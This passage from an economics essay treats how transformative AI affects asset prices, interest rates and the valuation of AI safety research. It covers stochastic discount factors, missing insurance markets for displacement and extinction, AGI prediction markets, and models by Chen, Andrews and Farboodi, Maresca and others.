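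If the two people can also trade claims on displacement, the worker buys enough cover to consume about 1.35 under displacement instead of 0.75, and in exchange consumes about 1.06 instead of 1.5 in the other state. Both people are better off, and they now agree that the displacement project is worth 0.36. The price of the bond falls from 1.00 to 0.83, an interest rate of 21% over the period, because the two no longer need the bond as a substitute for insurance. The old interest rate would therefore be wrong in the new economy, even for safe projects.

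The example also shows why the size of a project matters. Suppose that, without the insurance market, the worker can buy only one whole unit of the displacement project. It would raise their consumption in that state from 0.75 to 1.75. The most they would pay is the p that solves

ln(1 − p) + 0.5 ln(1.75) = 0.5 ln(0.75),

which is about 0.35. That is roughly half of the 0.67 that the first small unit is worth. For the owner, who is already rich under displacement, the value falls only from 0.25 to 0.18.

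### What other prices reveal about the project

An arbitrage is a trade that costs nothing, can never lose and might gain. If the displacement project sold for 1 or more, anyone able to sell it could use the proceeds to buy the bond for 1.00. The bond would cover what they owed under displacement and leave them with a unit in the other state. If the project cost nothing, anyone could take it and be paid if displacement happened, with no risk of loss. So if there is no arbitrage, the price must be between 0 and 1. The bond market alone cannot narrow that range.

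Any pair of positive values for M that averages 1 prices the bond correctly, including the worker's (0.67 and 1.33) and the owner's (1.50 and 0.50). Adding some amount to M in one state and subtracting it in the other leaves the bond price unchanged but changes the value of the project. The stochastic discount factor is unique only if any change to M would change the price of at least one traded asset.

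One more asset would be enough to give the project a market price. Suppose shares in an AI company cost 1.00 and pay 2 under displacement and 0.5 otherwise. Buying two thirds of a share and borrowing one third of a bond pays 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 under displacement and 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 otherwise. This portfolio has the same payoff as the project and costs 0.33, so that is the project's market price. The worker and the owner would both accept that price if they could trade the shares and borrow freely. If the worker cannot borrow, the two may value the payoff differently even though the owner can replicate it.

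When no portfolio reproduces a payoff exactly, economists can still narrow the range of possible prices by ruling out investments too attractive to last. *Beyond Arbitrage* (Cochrane and Saa-Requejo 2000) does this by limiting the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's expected return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of its return. In one of its examples, a three-month option on a share index standing at $95 could cost anything up to $95 without creating an arbitrage, but limiting the Sharpe ratio lowers the maximum to $2.

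*Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing* (Bernardo and Ledoit, 2000) limits the gain-loss ratio instead. This ratio is an investment's expected gains divided by its expected losses, with each state weighted by how much a chosen benchmark investor values consumption there. A ratio of 1 is a fair deal for that investor. Limiting the ratio to L is equivalent to requiring that M divided by the benchmark investor's M be at most L times as high in any state as in any other. The table applies both methods to the displacement project.

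| Restriction | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| No arbitrage | 0 | 1 |
| Sharpe ratio of at most 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gain-loss ratio of at most 2, benchmark indifferent to risk | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gain-loss ratio of at most 2, worker as benchmark | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gain-loss ratio of at most 2, owner as benchmark | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The last two ranges do not overlap. The method narrows the price range only after someone chooses whose valuation to start from, and the worker and the owner disagree about that choice.

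A deeper problem with applying these limits to safety research is that they assume investors would take any exceptionally good deal. That is plausible for an option that professionals trade all day, but the worker and the owner have no way to trade the displacement project, even though both would gain if the owner sold the worker a little of it at any price between 0.25 and 0.67. An extreme valuation can therefore persist, and a limit that excludes it may exclude the true value to the people affected. The third row of the table, for example, excludes the owner's 0.25.

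### When people disagree about the odds

So far, the worker and the owner have agreed that the two states are equally likely. People with different timelines disagree about the odds, but this alone does not make the Euler equation for bonds fail.

Suppose that two people each receive 1 today and will later receive 2 if there is an AI boom or 1 if there is not. Both have log utility and no time preference, but one thinks a boom is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely. Before trading, the first values a safe bond that pays 1 later at 0.60, and the second values it at 0.90. The first therefore borrows from the second until the first owes about 0.13 units. Both then value the bond at 0.72, each using their own probabilities.

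The bond's price of 0.72 correctly shows how each of them trades safe consumption over time, but it shows much less about what they expect. A claim that pays 1 only in a boom is worth 0.47 to the first person and 0.08 to the second. A claim that pays 1 only without a boom is worth 0.25 to the first and 0.64 to the second. For each person the two values add up to 0.72, so they value the bond equally despite this wide disagreement.

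### Why safety research is not like a bond

For many assets, the correction for risk matters more than the interest rate. Cochrane (2001), in *Asset Pricing*, puts the average real return on US shares over the previous fifty years at about 9% a year. Interest rates accounted for about 1 percentage point of that return, and the other 8 were compensation for risk.

The covariance formula implies that the safe rate is enough to discount payoffs unrelated to people's future wealth, even when no portfolio reproduces them. For example, a research project might have a 30% chance of success regardless of how AI affects workers, and pay its beneficiary one unit if it succeeds. The worker and the owner would both value a small share in it at 0.30 per unit. The safe rate is therefore right for the risk that research fails for purely technical reasons.

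The bond rate can also come close when a project benefits everyone equally. If the displacement project gave one small unit to the worker and one to the owner, they would together pay 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.92 for the two units. Discounting at the bond rate gives 1.00, which is 9% too much, because the error for the worker largely offsets the error for the owner. The bond rate would undervalue the benefits by a quarter if they all went to displaced workers, and would value them at twice their worth if they all went to owners.

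A lot of safety research pays off mainly in particular states, so its value also depends on how likely people think those states are. For the two people who disagree about a boom, research that pays off only in a boom is worth nearly six times as much to one as to the other, although they pay the same price for a bond.

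## Which markets are missing for outcomes after transformative AI?

People cannot buy claims on most outcomes after transformative AI. If they could buy a claim on every outcome that safety research affects, market prices could be used to value the research outcome by outcome. Nobody can collect on extinction, insure a career against automation or trade with people who are not born yet. Bets on when transformative AI will arrive are tiny. Ordinary investors cannot buy much of the equity in AI companies, and nobody can buy shares in companies that do not exist yet. Courts might not enforce contracts after a transformation. Separately, the producers of safety knowledge cannot charge most of the people it protects.

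### Extinction and extreme abundance

Because M is zero after extinction, a claim that pays only after extinction has a price of zero, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two. An analyst who values research by adding up its payoffs at market prices therefore gives extinction no weight. Research that only prevents extinction seems to add no value, because it changes no payoff in any state where payoffs have a nonzero price.

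Bond prices reflect the risk of extinction because it raises the interest rate. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the chance of surviving thirty years is 74%, so a thirty-year bond is worth 26% less than it would be without the risk. But the prospect of extreme abundance also lowers bond prices.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call extinction "doom" and an economy without material scarcity "bliss". In their model, one of the two may occur at an unknown date T. Until then, wellbeing depends on consumption in the usual way. After T, wellbeing does not depend on the assets people own, because dead people cannot spend money and people with unlimited consumption have no use for more. The stochastic discount factor therefore takes its usual value before T and is zero afterwards.

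A bond's price depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives before repayment, but not on whether it brings doom or bliss. The model assumes complete markets, so creating more financial assets would not help.

Suppose that over the next thirty years there is a 20% chance of doom, a 10% chance of bliss and a 70% chance of an ordinary future. If M averages 0.6 in the ordinary future and is zero in the other two, a thirty-year bond costs 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Research that moved half the probability of doom to bliss would leave this price unchanged. Shifting ten percentage points from the ordinary future to either bliss or doom would lower it to 0.36. Andrews and Farboodi set wellbeing after T to zero because its level doesn't affect any price. But for a safety funder, the difference in wellbeing between doom and bliss may be the main reason to fund the research.

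The later version of the paper adds a check for changes in the combined chance of doom and bliss. Andrews and Farboodi compare two assets that pay out on the same date. If the chance that M is zero rises from 10% to 20%, both prices fall by 11% and their ratio stays the same, so a change in the ratio must have another cause. The check also cannot distinguish doom from bliss.

The result is exact only if abundance makes money worthless, and M was still about 0.05 after the twentyfold boom described earlier. Disasters that people survive raise bond prices instead. If M is otherwise 1 and γ = 2, a 1% chance that consumption falls by 90% raises the price of a bond from 1.00 to 1.99, while a 1% chance of extinction lowers it to 0.99.

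### Bets on arrival and alignment

People can bet on something close to the arrival of transformative AI. In June 2026, the prediction market Polymarket offered a contract that pays $1 if OpenAI announces by the end of the year that it has created artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* recorded 504 traders, $78,000 of trading and about $9,000 of liquidity. A Polymarket contract on whether Nvidia would be the largest company at the end of June had $3.15 million of trading, about forty times as much. The previous year's AGI contract drew $358,000, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*.

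Kalshi, a US exchange, offers later dates. In April 2026, the prices shown in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* implied a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

Both exchanges rely mainly on OpenAI to settle the bet. Polymarket also accepts a consensus of credible reporting, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists the arbiter as UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes. OpenAI could announce AGI long before the economy changes, or the economy could be transformed by another company while OpenAI announces nothing. The market is also far too small for a funder who wants an extra $10 million if timelines are short.

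Even in a larger market with better rules, prices would be biased estimates of probability. Suppose everyone thinks a boom is 50% likely and expects it to double their consumption before the contract settles. With log utility, a dollar in the boom is worth half as much to them as a dollar without it, so they would pay only 33 cents, rather than 50, for a contract that pays $1 in a boom. If they expected consumption to rise twentyfold, they would pay less than 5 cents. The bias is small for bets that settle before people get richer, but those bets are on announcements or test results, not the transformation itself.

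A bet on alignment would be harder to settle than a bet on when transformative AI arrives. Someone would have to judge whether an AI system has the goals its makers intended, and a misaligned system might behave well until the contract expires. A severe failure might leave nobody to pay the winners. So even with an accurate market price for the arrival date, a funder would not know how likely the arrival is to go well.

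### Firms and people that do not exist yet

Some of the most valuable AI companies are still private. OpenAI reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). That month, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 66% chance that Anthropic would list at between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Until these companies list, most people can own them only through listed companies that have invested in them.

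Listing will largely close that gap, but nobody can buy shares in a company that hasn't been founded yet. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) point out that innovators cannot sell claims on their future ideas, so shareholders miss part of the gains from innovation even when they own the innovating firms. One reason is that a person who had sold all the profits from their future ideas would have little incentive to develop any.

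Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, modelled how this gap affects prices. In the working-paper version, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2009), living people can trade claims on every future state with each other, and the only missing market is the one between them and people not yet born.

Each year, newcomers replace a small fraction of the population. Some are workers and some are entrepreneurs with new products. New products raise total output but take sales from existing firms, and they make older workers' skills less useful. In the main calibration, newly arrived entrepreneurs own 90% of the value of new products. With ordinary preferences, the stochastic discount factor over one year is

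M = e^(−ρ) × [(Y₁/Y₀) × (1 − s)/(1 − d)]^(−γ).

Y is total consumption, d is the fraction of people whom newcomers replace, and s is the share of next year's consumption that goes to newcomers. The square bracket contains the consumption growth of people alive in both years, since only they can trade today.

Suppose total consumption grows by 5% in a year of rapid innovation, newcomers replace 2% of the population, and they take 10% of consumption. Everyone else's consumption is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90/0.98 = 0.964, so it falls by almost 4%. With γ = 2 and no time preference, an analyst who looks at total consumption would value an extra unit in that year at 0.91, but it is worth 1.08 to the people who can trade today.

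Innovation is therefore a risk for existing investors even when it makes the economy richer. They accept lower average returns on the shares of innovative firms because those shares do relatively well when innovation hurts everyone else. The interest rate is also lower than growth in total consumption would suggest, because existing people's consumption grows more slowly and less predictably than the total.

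Gârleanu and colleagues tested the model with surveys of American households. They measured displacement as the change in existing households' consumption relative to the national total. From 1984 to 2003, displacement had a correlation of 0.27 with the return gap between established and innovative firms, while growth in total consumption had almost none. Twenty yearly observations are too few to establish much, but the researchers found a similar relation using differences in consumption between cohorts from 1927 to 1995. The model needs high risk aversion to match share returns. With γ = 10, it produces an average return on shares 4 percentage points above the safe rate, compared with 6.1 in their data.

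Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) argue in *Drifting apart* that new firms enrich a small part of the population and create a risk for investors who own existing firms. National growth forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how much most people would value protection after an AI boom.

Governments can partly stand in for trade between generations. A pension scheme can promise retired people a fixed income and let younger or later workers absorb the gains and losses. In *Pensions and Intergenerational Risk-sharing in General Equilibrium*, Beetsma and Bovenberg find that only a funded scheme with promised benefits and a suitable investment policy shares the risks optimally. Boelaars and Mehlkopf (2019) find much smaller gains from sharing risk if wages and share prices move together in the long run, because a shock that hurts today's savers then also hurts later workers.

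Market prices also leave out future people's own interests, because future people cannot trade today. They would presumably pay a great deal to exist and to live in a safe world. In Jones's model, counting as many future people as are alive now nearly doubled the optimal level of safety spending.

### How much people might pay for AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) applies the displacement model to a sudden leap in AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, gave them an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts, corrected some errors by hand and wrote the preface.

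In the model, a singularity has a fixed chance of happening each year. It raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. The owners of private AI companies get the rest. The household cannot buy those companies, but it can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends rise from 15% to 32% of the economy. Since the economy also grows by half, these dividends more than triple, while dividends on other shares rise by only 20%.

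The price-dividend ratio is the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend. With γ = 4, the model gives these ratios:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If transformative AI has a 1% chance of arriving each year and there is no extinction risk, AI shares trade at twice the price-dividend ratio of other shares. Extinction risk narrows the gap because shares can't insure investors against extinction.

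Almost all of the gap comes from the household's inability to insure itself fully. If the singularity left the household's share of consumption unchanged, Chen's equations would give ratios of about 9.1 and 8.8. With lower risk aversion (γ = 2), AI shares would still trade at about 1.8 times the ratio of other shares. The result depends more on the assumption that listed AI companies gain so much. The model fixes the household's loss in advance, so it shows how much people would pay for AI shares but not how well the shares would protect them.

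Chen compares these results with the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, which has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. The difference is weak evidence for the model, because faster growth in technology companies' earnings could explain much of it.

In the calibration, an extra dollar after a singularity is worth about 2.80 to the household, whose consumption has fallen. An analyst who used total national consumption would value it at about 0.18, a sixteenth as much, so research that protects ordinary people from displacement would look like a poor investment.

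According to Chen's Proposition 3, a sufficiently risk-averse household without full insurance would stop AI development if it could, even when good singularities are more likely than bad ones, while a household with full insurance would not. Chen acknowledges in the preface that the proposition is wrong as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out. One problem is that the model assigns extinction a wellbeing of zero but uses a utility function that is negative at every level of consumption, so extinction ranks above being alive.

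The paper's numerical example gives the same answer without extinction risk, but by a small margin. With γ = 10 and a 70% chance that a singularity is good, the household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to stop AI, but not 1.3%. Part of the demand to slow AI down could therefore come from missing insurance, and better insurance would reduce that demand.

### Insurance for wages

A worker who fears automation would like insurance that replaces lost wages for the rest of their career. Private insurers have good reasons not to sell it. Workers who know their jobs are at risk would be the most eager to buy it, and insured workers would have less reason to retrain or accept a new job. Insurers would also struggle to tell whether AI caused a particular pay cut. Unemployment benefits cover lost income only temporarily, for up to 26 weeks in most American states.

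The hardest problem for wage insurance is that workers would make claims at the same time. If 1,000 workers each have an independent 5% chance of losing their jobs, an insurer can expect about 50 claims and will almost never face more than 75. If there is instead a 5% chance that AI replaces all of them at once, the insurer faces either no claims or 1,000. When all 1,000 lose their jobs, there are no employed workers whose premiums could cover the claims. The insurer would need assets that rise in value when AI displaces workers, such as AI shares, so wage insurance depends on the market for AI shares.

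This is the gap that made the bond rate undervalue protection for the worker in the worker-and-owner example.

### Contracts after a transformation

Every financial claim depends on someone enforcing it. After transformative AI, a government might nationalise AI companies or tax away most of their profits, a small group might seize power, or AI systems might control resources regardless of legal ownership. Investors who fear these outcomes will pay less for any asset meant to pay off after the transformation.

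Suppose investors think a boom is 30% likely, value a dollar in the boom at half a dollar today, and think they would have a 60% chance of collecting on a claim if the boom happened. A claim that pays $1 in the boom is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = $0.09 to them. An analyst who assumes that the claim will always be honored in a boom would conclude that investors give the boom a 0.09 / 0.5 = 18% chance instead of 30%.

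Investors discount assets for the risk of losing their property, and prices that include this discount undervalue some safety research. Research that keeps AI systems under human control can protect people even if courts no longer recognise their shares, so its benefits should not be discounted for that risk.

Some changes to property rights would help workers. Chen considers a larger singularity in which output rises tenfold while the household's share falls to a twentieth of its old level. Without government help, the household's consumption would halve. A 30% tax on AI owners would raise it to 3.5 times its starting level, even if the government wasted 27% of the revenue. Such a tax could replace much of the missing wage insurance, but only if the government could still collect it. Investors who expect the tax will also pay less for any AI shares it covers, so a low share price does not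 necessarily mean they doubt AI's potential.

### Safety knowledge

Safety knowledge is a public good. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and its discoverer cannot easily keep anyone from benefiting. Suppose a discovery lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If each life is valued at $10 million, as in Jones, the discovery is worth $10 to each American and about $3.4 billion to all 340 million of them. The discoverer cannot charge them for it, because it protects even those who refuse to pay.

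This failure would remain even if everyone could insure against every risk. Once the worker and the owner could insure each other, they agreed that a payoff of one unit under displacement was worth 0.36. A research project that cost 0.50 and gave each of them that payoff would be worth 0.72 in total, but neither would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the other pay. Complete insurance leads them to agree on the value of the benefit, but it doesn't give the researcher a way to charge them for it.

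Missing insurance can distort the value of even a purely private good, such as a training course that protects one worker from automation. The worker can buy the course and keep the whole benefit, but its value to them depends on which other risks they can insure.

AI companies can profit from some safety work, since customers will pay for reliable products. They have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders or to do research that also helps their competitors. Making companies liable for accidents would help with moderate harms. But damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything a company owns, and nobody could sue after extinction.

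Estimates of the value of safety research based on what companies spend on it, or on the revenue it brings in, leave out most of the people who benefit from it. Changing the discount rate cannot correct this, because the estimates would leave out just as many people if the benefits arrived tomorrow.

### How far existing assets fill the gaps

A payoff does not need its own market if other assets can reproduce it, as AI shares and bonds did for the displacement project. AI shares, land and long bonds could cover some of the risks discussed here.

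| Asset | What it can protect against | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Listed AI shares | Displacement that makes existing AI companies richer | Profits that go to private or future companies |
| Land | A boom in which goods become cheap but space stays scarce | Taxes, seizure and falling demand for particular places |
| Long inflation-indexed bonds | Poverty after a disaster that people and governments survive | The difference between extinction and abundance |

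AI shares probably cover the most outcomes, but the earlier example worked because it had only two future states. Suppose a share pays 3.2 if existing AI companies win the market and 0.8 if new companies do, and AI displaces workers either way. A worker who buys enough shares to replace all their lost income if existing companies win would replace only a quarter of it if new companies win. Gârleanu and Panageas (2022), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, find that more disruption makes shares in existing listed companies riskier. Many people with the most wages to lose also have little savings to buy shares with.

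Land is useful as a hedge because AI cannot produce more of it, so its rent could rise as other goods become cheap. But automation might reduce the value of living near today's offices. Land prices also depend on many things besides AI, so land is a rough hedge and its price is a poor source of information about timelines.

Investors can also sell an asset before the transformation. Someone with a short timeline could buy AI shares now, wait for others to adopt their view, and sell at a higher price with years left to spend the money. Selling early also reduces the enforcement problem, because the investor collects while courts still work. Frequent trading as news arrives can create payoffs that holding the same assets would not.

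This strategy works only if news arrives gradually and the investor can predict how prices will respond, so it gives no protection against a sudden breakthrough. Trading bonds this way also cannot replace a market on whether AI will be aligned, because in Andrews and Farboodi's model, an investor who expects extinction and one who expects abundance would both want to sell the same long bonds.

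## Would expecting transformative AI raise or lower interest rates?

Expecting transformative AI raises interest rates if bond buyers think they will soon be much richer or extinct, and lowers them if bond buyers mainly fear losing their income. The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model of each case. He assumes in both that AI speeds up growth enormously, but the safe real rate rises as high as 16% in the first and falls to near zero in the second.

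### Why growth and extinction both raise rates

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save for that date and would like to spend some of the money now. If everyone wants to borrow and few people want to lend, the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to wait. Fear of extinction also discourages saving. Chow and colleagues therefore predict higher real rates whether people expect AI to go well or badly. A 2026 version of their paper makes the same argument, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*

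In their illustration, with log utility and a rate of pure time preference (ρ) of 1%, raising growth from 1% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 2% to 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but there were a 3% yearly risk of extinction, the rate would rise to about 5%.

Investment should also push rates up. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argued in February 2026 that firms will need to borrow to use AI, while households will save less because they expect higher wages. Barr had already raised an estimate of the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have passed.

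These are long-run effects. Central bank policy can outweigh them over a year or two, so expectations about AI should affect long-bond yields more than overnight rates.

The 31% rate applies to a boom that is certain and has already begun. Suppose instead that growth stays at 1% for twenty years and then jumps to 30%. A thirty-year bond would yield 11.7% a year. If the boom has only a 50% chance of happening, the yield is 4.1%, because most of the bond's value comes from the future without a boom. A 50% chance of extinction in year twenty would give a yield of 4.3%. So even people who see a 50% chance of transformative AI within twenty years would require a thirty-year yield only about two percentage points higher than they would without it.

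### When the size of the boom is uncertain

Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate because people save more in case they become poor, as in Gollier's example of an economy that might shrink.

If the logarithm of consumption growth has a normal distribution with mean g and variance v, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v.

In ordinary times the last term is tiny. With γ = 2, a standard deviation of 2% lowers the rate by 0.08 percentage points, while one of 20% lowers it by 8 points. A large boom would still have a larger effect, since raising g from 1% to 10% adds 18 points. The standard deviation would have to reach 30% to cancel that increase.

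Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, with substantial risk. Their model sets risk aversion to 3 and separately sets the wish to smooth consumption over time to its level under log utility. With that level of smoothing, a certain rise in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the safe rate by five percentage points, but they find a rise of only about half a point. The extra return that investors require on shares rises by about three points, so most of AI's effect is on the price of risk.

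### Income that people cannot insure

The variance term describes a risk that everyone shares. People also face individual risks, such as losing a job, and they save more when they cannot insure against them, which is called precautionary saving. In a 1993 model by the economist Mark Huggett, households with unpredictable incomes can protect themselves only by trading a safe bond, and they can borrow only a limited amount. Everyone wants a reserve of bonds, so the interest rate is lower than it would be with full insurance. Rao Aiyagari's 1994 model adds factories and machines. Precautionary saving finances more of them, which lowers the return on capital. Aiyagari found that ordinary income risk has a modest effect on total saving, but that the effect is much larger when incomes vary a lot and losses last, as they would if AI ended people's careers.

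Suppose each person's consumption next year is national consumption multiplied by a personal factor x, which averages 1. If x is unrelated to national growth, then

r = ρ + γg − ln E[x^(−γ)].

Suppose there is a 5% chance that x is 0.5, and otherwise it is 1.026. With log utility, the last term is 2.5 percentage points. The risk therefore lowers the rate from 2% to −0.5% when growth is 1%, and from 31% to 28.5% when growth is 30%. Because the reduction is the same in both cases, faster growth still raises the rate one for one.

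Werning's model of the marginal saver, in which people consume their whole income each year, has this property. Chow and colleagues use the model to argue that their prediction holds even when markets are incomplete.

Werning's result requires personal risk to be unrelated to growth. That condition may fail with AI, because the technology that speeds up growth may also displace workers. Suppose consumption grows by 10% for workers who keep their jobs and halves for those who lose them. With log utility and ρ = 1%, a worker who is sure to keep their job would neither save nor borrow at an interest rate of 10.5%. A 9% chance of losing the job lowers that rate to about zero, even though workers' consumption still grows by 4.6% on average.

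Chow and colleagues also describe a model by Adrien Auclert, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub in which income risk does change with national output. In this model, the effect of growth on the interest rate depends on how the marginal saver's income responds to national income. Chow and colleagues conclude that growth still raises the rate, which is right as long as the marginal saver gains from growth, but the rate falls if AI makes the country richer and the marginal saver poorer.

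### Whether the winners can borrow from the losers

Suppose a worker and an owner each earn and consume 1 today. Both know for certain that AI will lower the worker's income to 0.75 and raise the owner's to 3. They have log utility and no time preference.

If the worker and the owner can lend to each other freely, the worker lends the owner 0.30 today and gets back 0.56 later. The interest rate over the period is 87.5%, equal to the growth in their total income. This is the result Chow and colleagues would predict.

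Now suppose that the owner cannot borrow, because lenders do not accept future AI profits as security. The worker still wants to save and would pay up to 1/0.75 = 1.33 for a bond that repays 1. If only a few bonds are available, they sell at that price and the interest rate is −25%. (If people can store goods without loss, the rate cannot fall below zero.) The rate has changed by more than a hundred percentage points, although neither person's expectations have changed.

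In reality, rich people can borrow, often against their shares, so the true rate would lie in between. But owners may want bonds too. Kim and Mehra model an economy without AI in which wealth becomes concentrated among fewer shareholders. These shareholders bear more of the economy's risk, so they buy bonds for safety. Workers also buy more bonds because their wages become less stable. The saving of both groups pushes real rates down.

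### A race to own capital

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds competition for wealth to the growth scenario of Chow and colleagues. Households earn wages until transformative AI arrives. AI then does all the work, productivity grows by 30% a year, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour is proportional to k^λ, where k is the capital it owns on the day AI arrives. When λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour than average. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less.

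Capital therefore has two benefits before AI arrives. It earns its usual return, and it improves the household's claim on future wages. The value of the second benefit is

chance of arrival next year × (λ/k) × value of the wages paid after arrival.

Bonds do not improve this claim, so if the interest rate were low, every household would borrow to buy capital. The rate therefore has to rise until borrowing no longer pays.

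Maresca calculated the rates for two timelines, one based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on forecasts from the site Metaculus, which gave a higher chance of transformative AI arriving in the next few years.

| Importance of wealth | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
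| Proportional shares (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Rich get much more (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

Without the race, expecting transformative AI barely changes the one-year interest rate. The race more than triples the rate. Most of that increase comes from having any race at all, and making wealth more important adds little.

Households in the race initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Without the race, they save less than usual and run down their capital for the first five to twelve years, because they expect to be rich. All households in the model are identical and save the same amount, so none gets ahead of the others. They would be better off if they all agreed to save less.

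The 16% rate equals these households' marginal rate of substitution, which is high because they consume so little today that an extra unit is very valuable to them. But a funder who discounts at 16% treats the race as unavoidable, whereas a government could end it by promising everyone an equal share of AI's earnings. The one-year rate would then be 3% (the case λ = 0).

The increase also depends on whether a household's claim is based on its capital or its net worth. In the model, a household can improve its claim by borrowing to buy capital, although its net worth stays the same. That makes sense if the claim comes from owning AI shares. If it came from political influence that depends on net worth, borrowing would not help. Maresca's equations would then make the bond rate equal to the return on capital, which falls as households accumulate capital, so the same race would lower interest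 rates.

### Savers who own no shares

Maresca's 2026 paper reaches the opposite result. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% in the baseline case while the safe rate falls to near zero. With log utility and ρ = 1%, the Ramsey rule would give a safe rate of 12% at that level of growth. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

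The difference is that some people in this model cannot buy shares. They live on their wages, and AI can automate most human work. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's explanation that these people save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They can save only in safe assets, so their extra demand pushes the safe rate down. They are like the worker in the example above, who pays 1.33 for a bond.

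An equity premium of more than 20% gives shareholders a strong incentive to borrow at the safe rate and buy more shares. If they did so without limit, the safe rate would rise again. It can stay near zero only if shareholders find more borrowing too risky or can't get it. The result therefore depends as much on how easily shareholders can borrow as on the workers' fear.

In both of Maresca's models, people worry about losing their wages to AI. In the 2025 model, everyone can respond by buying capital, so bonds have to offer a high return to compete. In the 2026 model, many people can protect themselves only with bonds, so they accept almost no return. Maresca regards the two models as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities.

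The American economy has features of both models. More than half of families own some shares, so the exclusion in the 2026 model is too strict for them. But many families own far too few to replace a lifetime of wages, and they could not join a race to save 80% of their income because most of it goes on rent and food. The low-rate model seems closer to most workers' situation, while the high-rate model may describe wealthy investors better.

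| Model | Growth | Safe real rate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, illustration | 30%, certain | 31% | People want to spend future wealth now |
| Maresca 2025, with a race | 30% after an uncertain arrival date | 10–16% for one year | Capital brings a claim on AI's earnings |
| Wachter and Wachter | About 7%, very uncertain | Up by about 0.5 points | Risk offsets most of the effect of growth |
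| Maresca 2026 | 11% | Near zero | Workers without shares buy bonds |

The 2026 paper also finds that bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. Long-term yields in that economy would give almost no sign that growth was about to increase fivefold.

### Rates that rise first and fall later

The effect can also change over time. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy that can settle with either a small or a large stock of capital. Moving to the larger stock requires a period of optimism, when high share prices encourage firms to invest. The interest rate rises during this period because the owners of capital must postpone consumption to pay for the investment, and they do so only at a higher rate. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy keeps the larger stock even after share prices fall, with higher wages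 and a lower real interest rate than at the start. If the optimism ends too early, the economy returns to the smaller stock.

The rich save a larger share of any extra income than workers do, so when AI moves income from wages to profits, more money is available to finance capital and less is spent on what the capital produces.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) modelled the second of these effects in June 2026. In two of their scenarios, AI raises growth and the natural rate rises with it. In a third, displaced workers buy less, so firms foresee a shrinking market and stop investing in further automation. Growth and the natural rate both rise at first, but growth then drops below its historical trend and the natural rate ends up lower than it was before AI.

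This scenario gives some support to an argument made by Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, and by Stephen Miran as a Fed governor in 2025. They argue that AI reduces production costs and inflation, so the central bank can keep interest rates lower. Lower costs alone would reduce inflation without necessarily changing the real return on saving. But if people's spending cannot keep up with what AI can produce, the real return has to fall too.

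### Safer government debt

AI can also lower Treasury yields by making it easier for the US government to pay its debts. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from estimates by the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue by more than spending, improving the government's finances.

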